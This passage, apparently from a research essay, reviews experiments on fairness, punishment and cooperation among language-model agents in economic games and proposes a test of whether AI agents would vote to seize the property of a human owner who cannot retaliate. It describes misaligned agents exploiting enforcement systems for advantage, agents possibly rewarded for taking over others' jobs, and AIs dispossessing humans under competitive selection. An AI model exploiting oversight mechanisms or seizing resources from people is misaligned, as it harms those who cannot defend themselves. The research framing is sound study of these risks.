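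Other experiments give mixed results. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models judged 60 proposed splits of 30 dollars between two other players. They could accept a split and collect 10 dollars, or punish the proposer at a cost to themselves. Several models punished unfair splits about as often as humans do, which suggests that a model may defend a passive victim. Humans also reward those who punish unfairness, but *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that agents based on GPT-4o ignored a partner's record of doing so unless the prompt told them to consider past behaviour.

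Punishment may not improve how models behave either. In a game where players pay into a common fund, it raised humans' last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, 2026). Agents can also abuse the power to punish. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents used simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to, but that better-designed systems resisted this.

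### Habit or incentive

If models were fair because fairness benefited them, they should become less fair when it no longer did. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games played with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Humans cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent with changing ones. Qwen always cooperated in both, and the largest fall for any model was from 93 to 88 per cent. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Qwen3-235B contributed more to a common fund when its partners contributed nothing, even though those contributions were wasted.

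This looks like a considerate habit. But the newer models in *CoopEval* nearly always cheated when they met another player only once. Their instructions were to maximise their own points, which may explain much of the difference. If one line of instructions can override the habit, it would offer little protection among AIs with selfish goals.

Competition could also weaken the habit. In the *CoopEval* simulation, selection made cooperation nearly universal among agents that could reward one another or sign contracts. When agents met only once, selection pushed out GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated. Kindness to a human who cannot repay it is similar to cooperation in a single meeting, unless other AIs reward that kindness.

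Training can have similar effects. Tewolde and colleagues cite *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) as evidence that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. In their own games, however, models without such training also cheated. In the experiment with the shared computing budget, a company that trained agents only on the total score would probably have rewarded them for taking over others' jobs.

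There are also reasons to think the habit could last. Opus 5 left other agents' jobs alone even though interference was often associated with higher scores, so competition has not yet removed such restraint from every strong model. Companies don't train models only to score well in games, and customers may refuse to buy an agent that harms their colleagues. This pressure would weaken if AIs became the main customers and built their own successors.

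The habit of sparing humans might last a long time even without such support if it costs little. Suppose considerate and ruthless AIs start out equally common, and sparing humans costs the considerate ones 1 per cent of their income. If each kind grows in proportion to its income, the considerate AIs are half as common as the ruthless ones after 69 rounds of growth, and a tenth as common after 229. If the cost is 10 per cent, they are a tenth as common after 22 rounds. Humans would therefore be safer if they owned little, because sparing them would cost less, as in the break-even calculation for the precedent argument. None of these experiments retrained agents over several generations to test whether the habit declines.

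### A test with an owner who cannot repay

No published experiment seems to include an owner who cannot repay or retaliate and who lives among AIs that could take their property. A simple experiment could modify the shopping simulation by giving the second agent the money and letting the first use a command to take it. This would test whether models rob the helpless, but testing the precedent argument would also require other owners who can see what happens.

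In a fuller version, eight agents from different companies could trade and invest for an unknown number of rounds, each told to maximise its own wealth. The same register would list their property and that of a ninth owner, who receives an income but cannot work, vote or punish. A majority of the eight could cancel her title and divide her property.

The researchers would describe the ninth owner as a human in some games and as a retired AI in others. They would also vary her share of all wealth, from 1 to 50 per cent, and whether the active agents might later retire too. If the agents robbed her in 20 per cent of games in one condition and 50 per cent in another, the difference would be about three times its standard error, with 40 games in each condition.

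The most important measurement would be how the eight agents behave after a robbery. If the precedent argument is right, they should invest less or avoid those who voted for it. Their new wealth might also change how they invest, so in comparison games the ninth owner would die without heirs and the register would divide her property among them in the same way. If they invested less after the robbery than after the inheritance, they would probably fear for their own titles. If that difference appeared only when the victim was a retired AI, they would be following a rule that protects AIs for life and leaves humans out.

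The researchers could then retrain the agents for several generations, rewarding only their final wealth, and repeat the games. If the agents stopped sparing the human, their earlier restraint probably came from being trained to be considerate. If they kept sparing her, mainly when other agents could see their votes, Assadi would have evidence that the incentives he describes can work.
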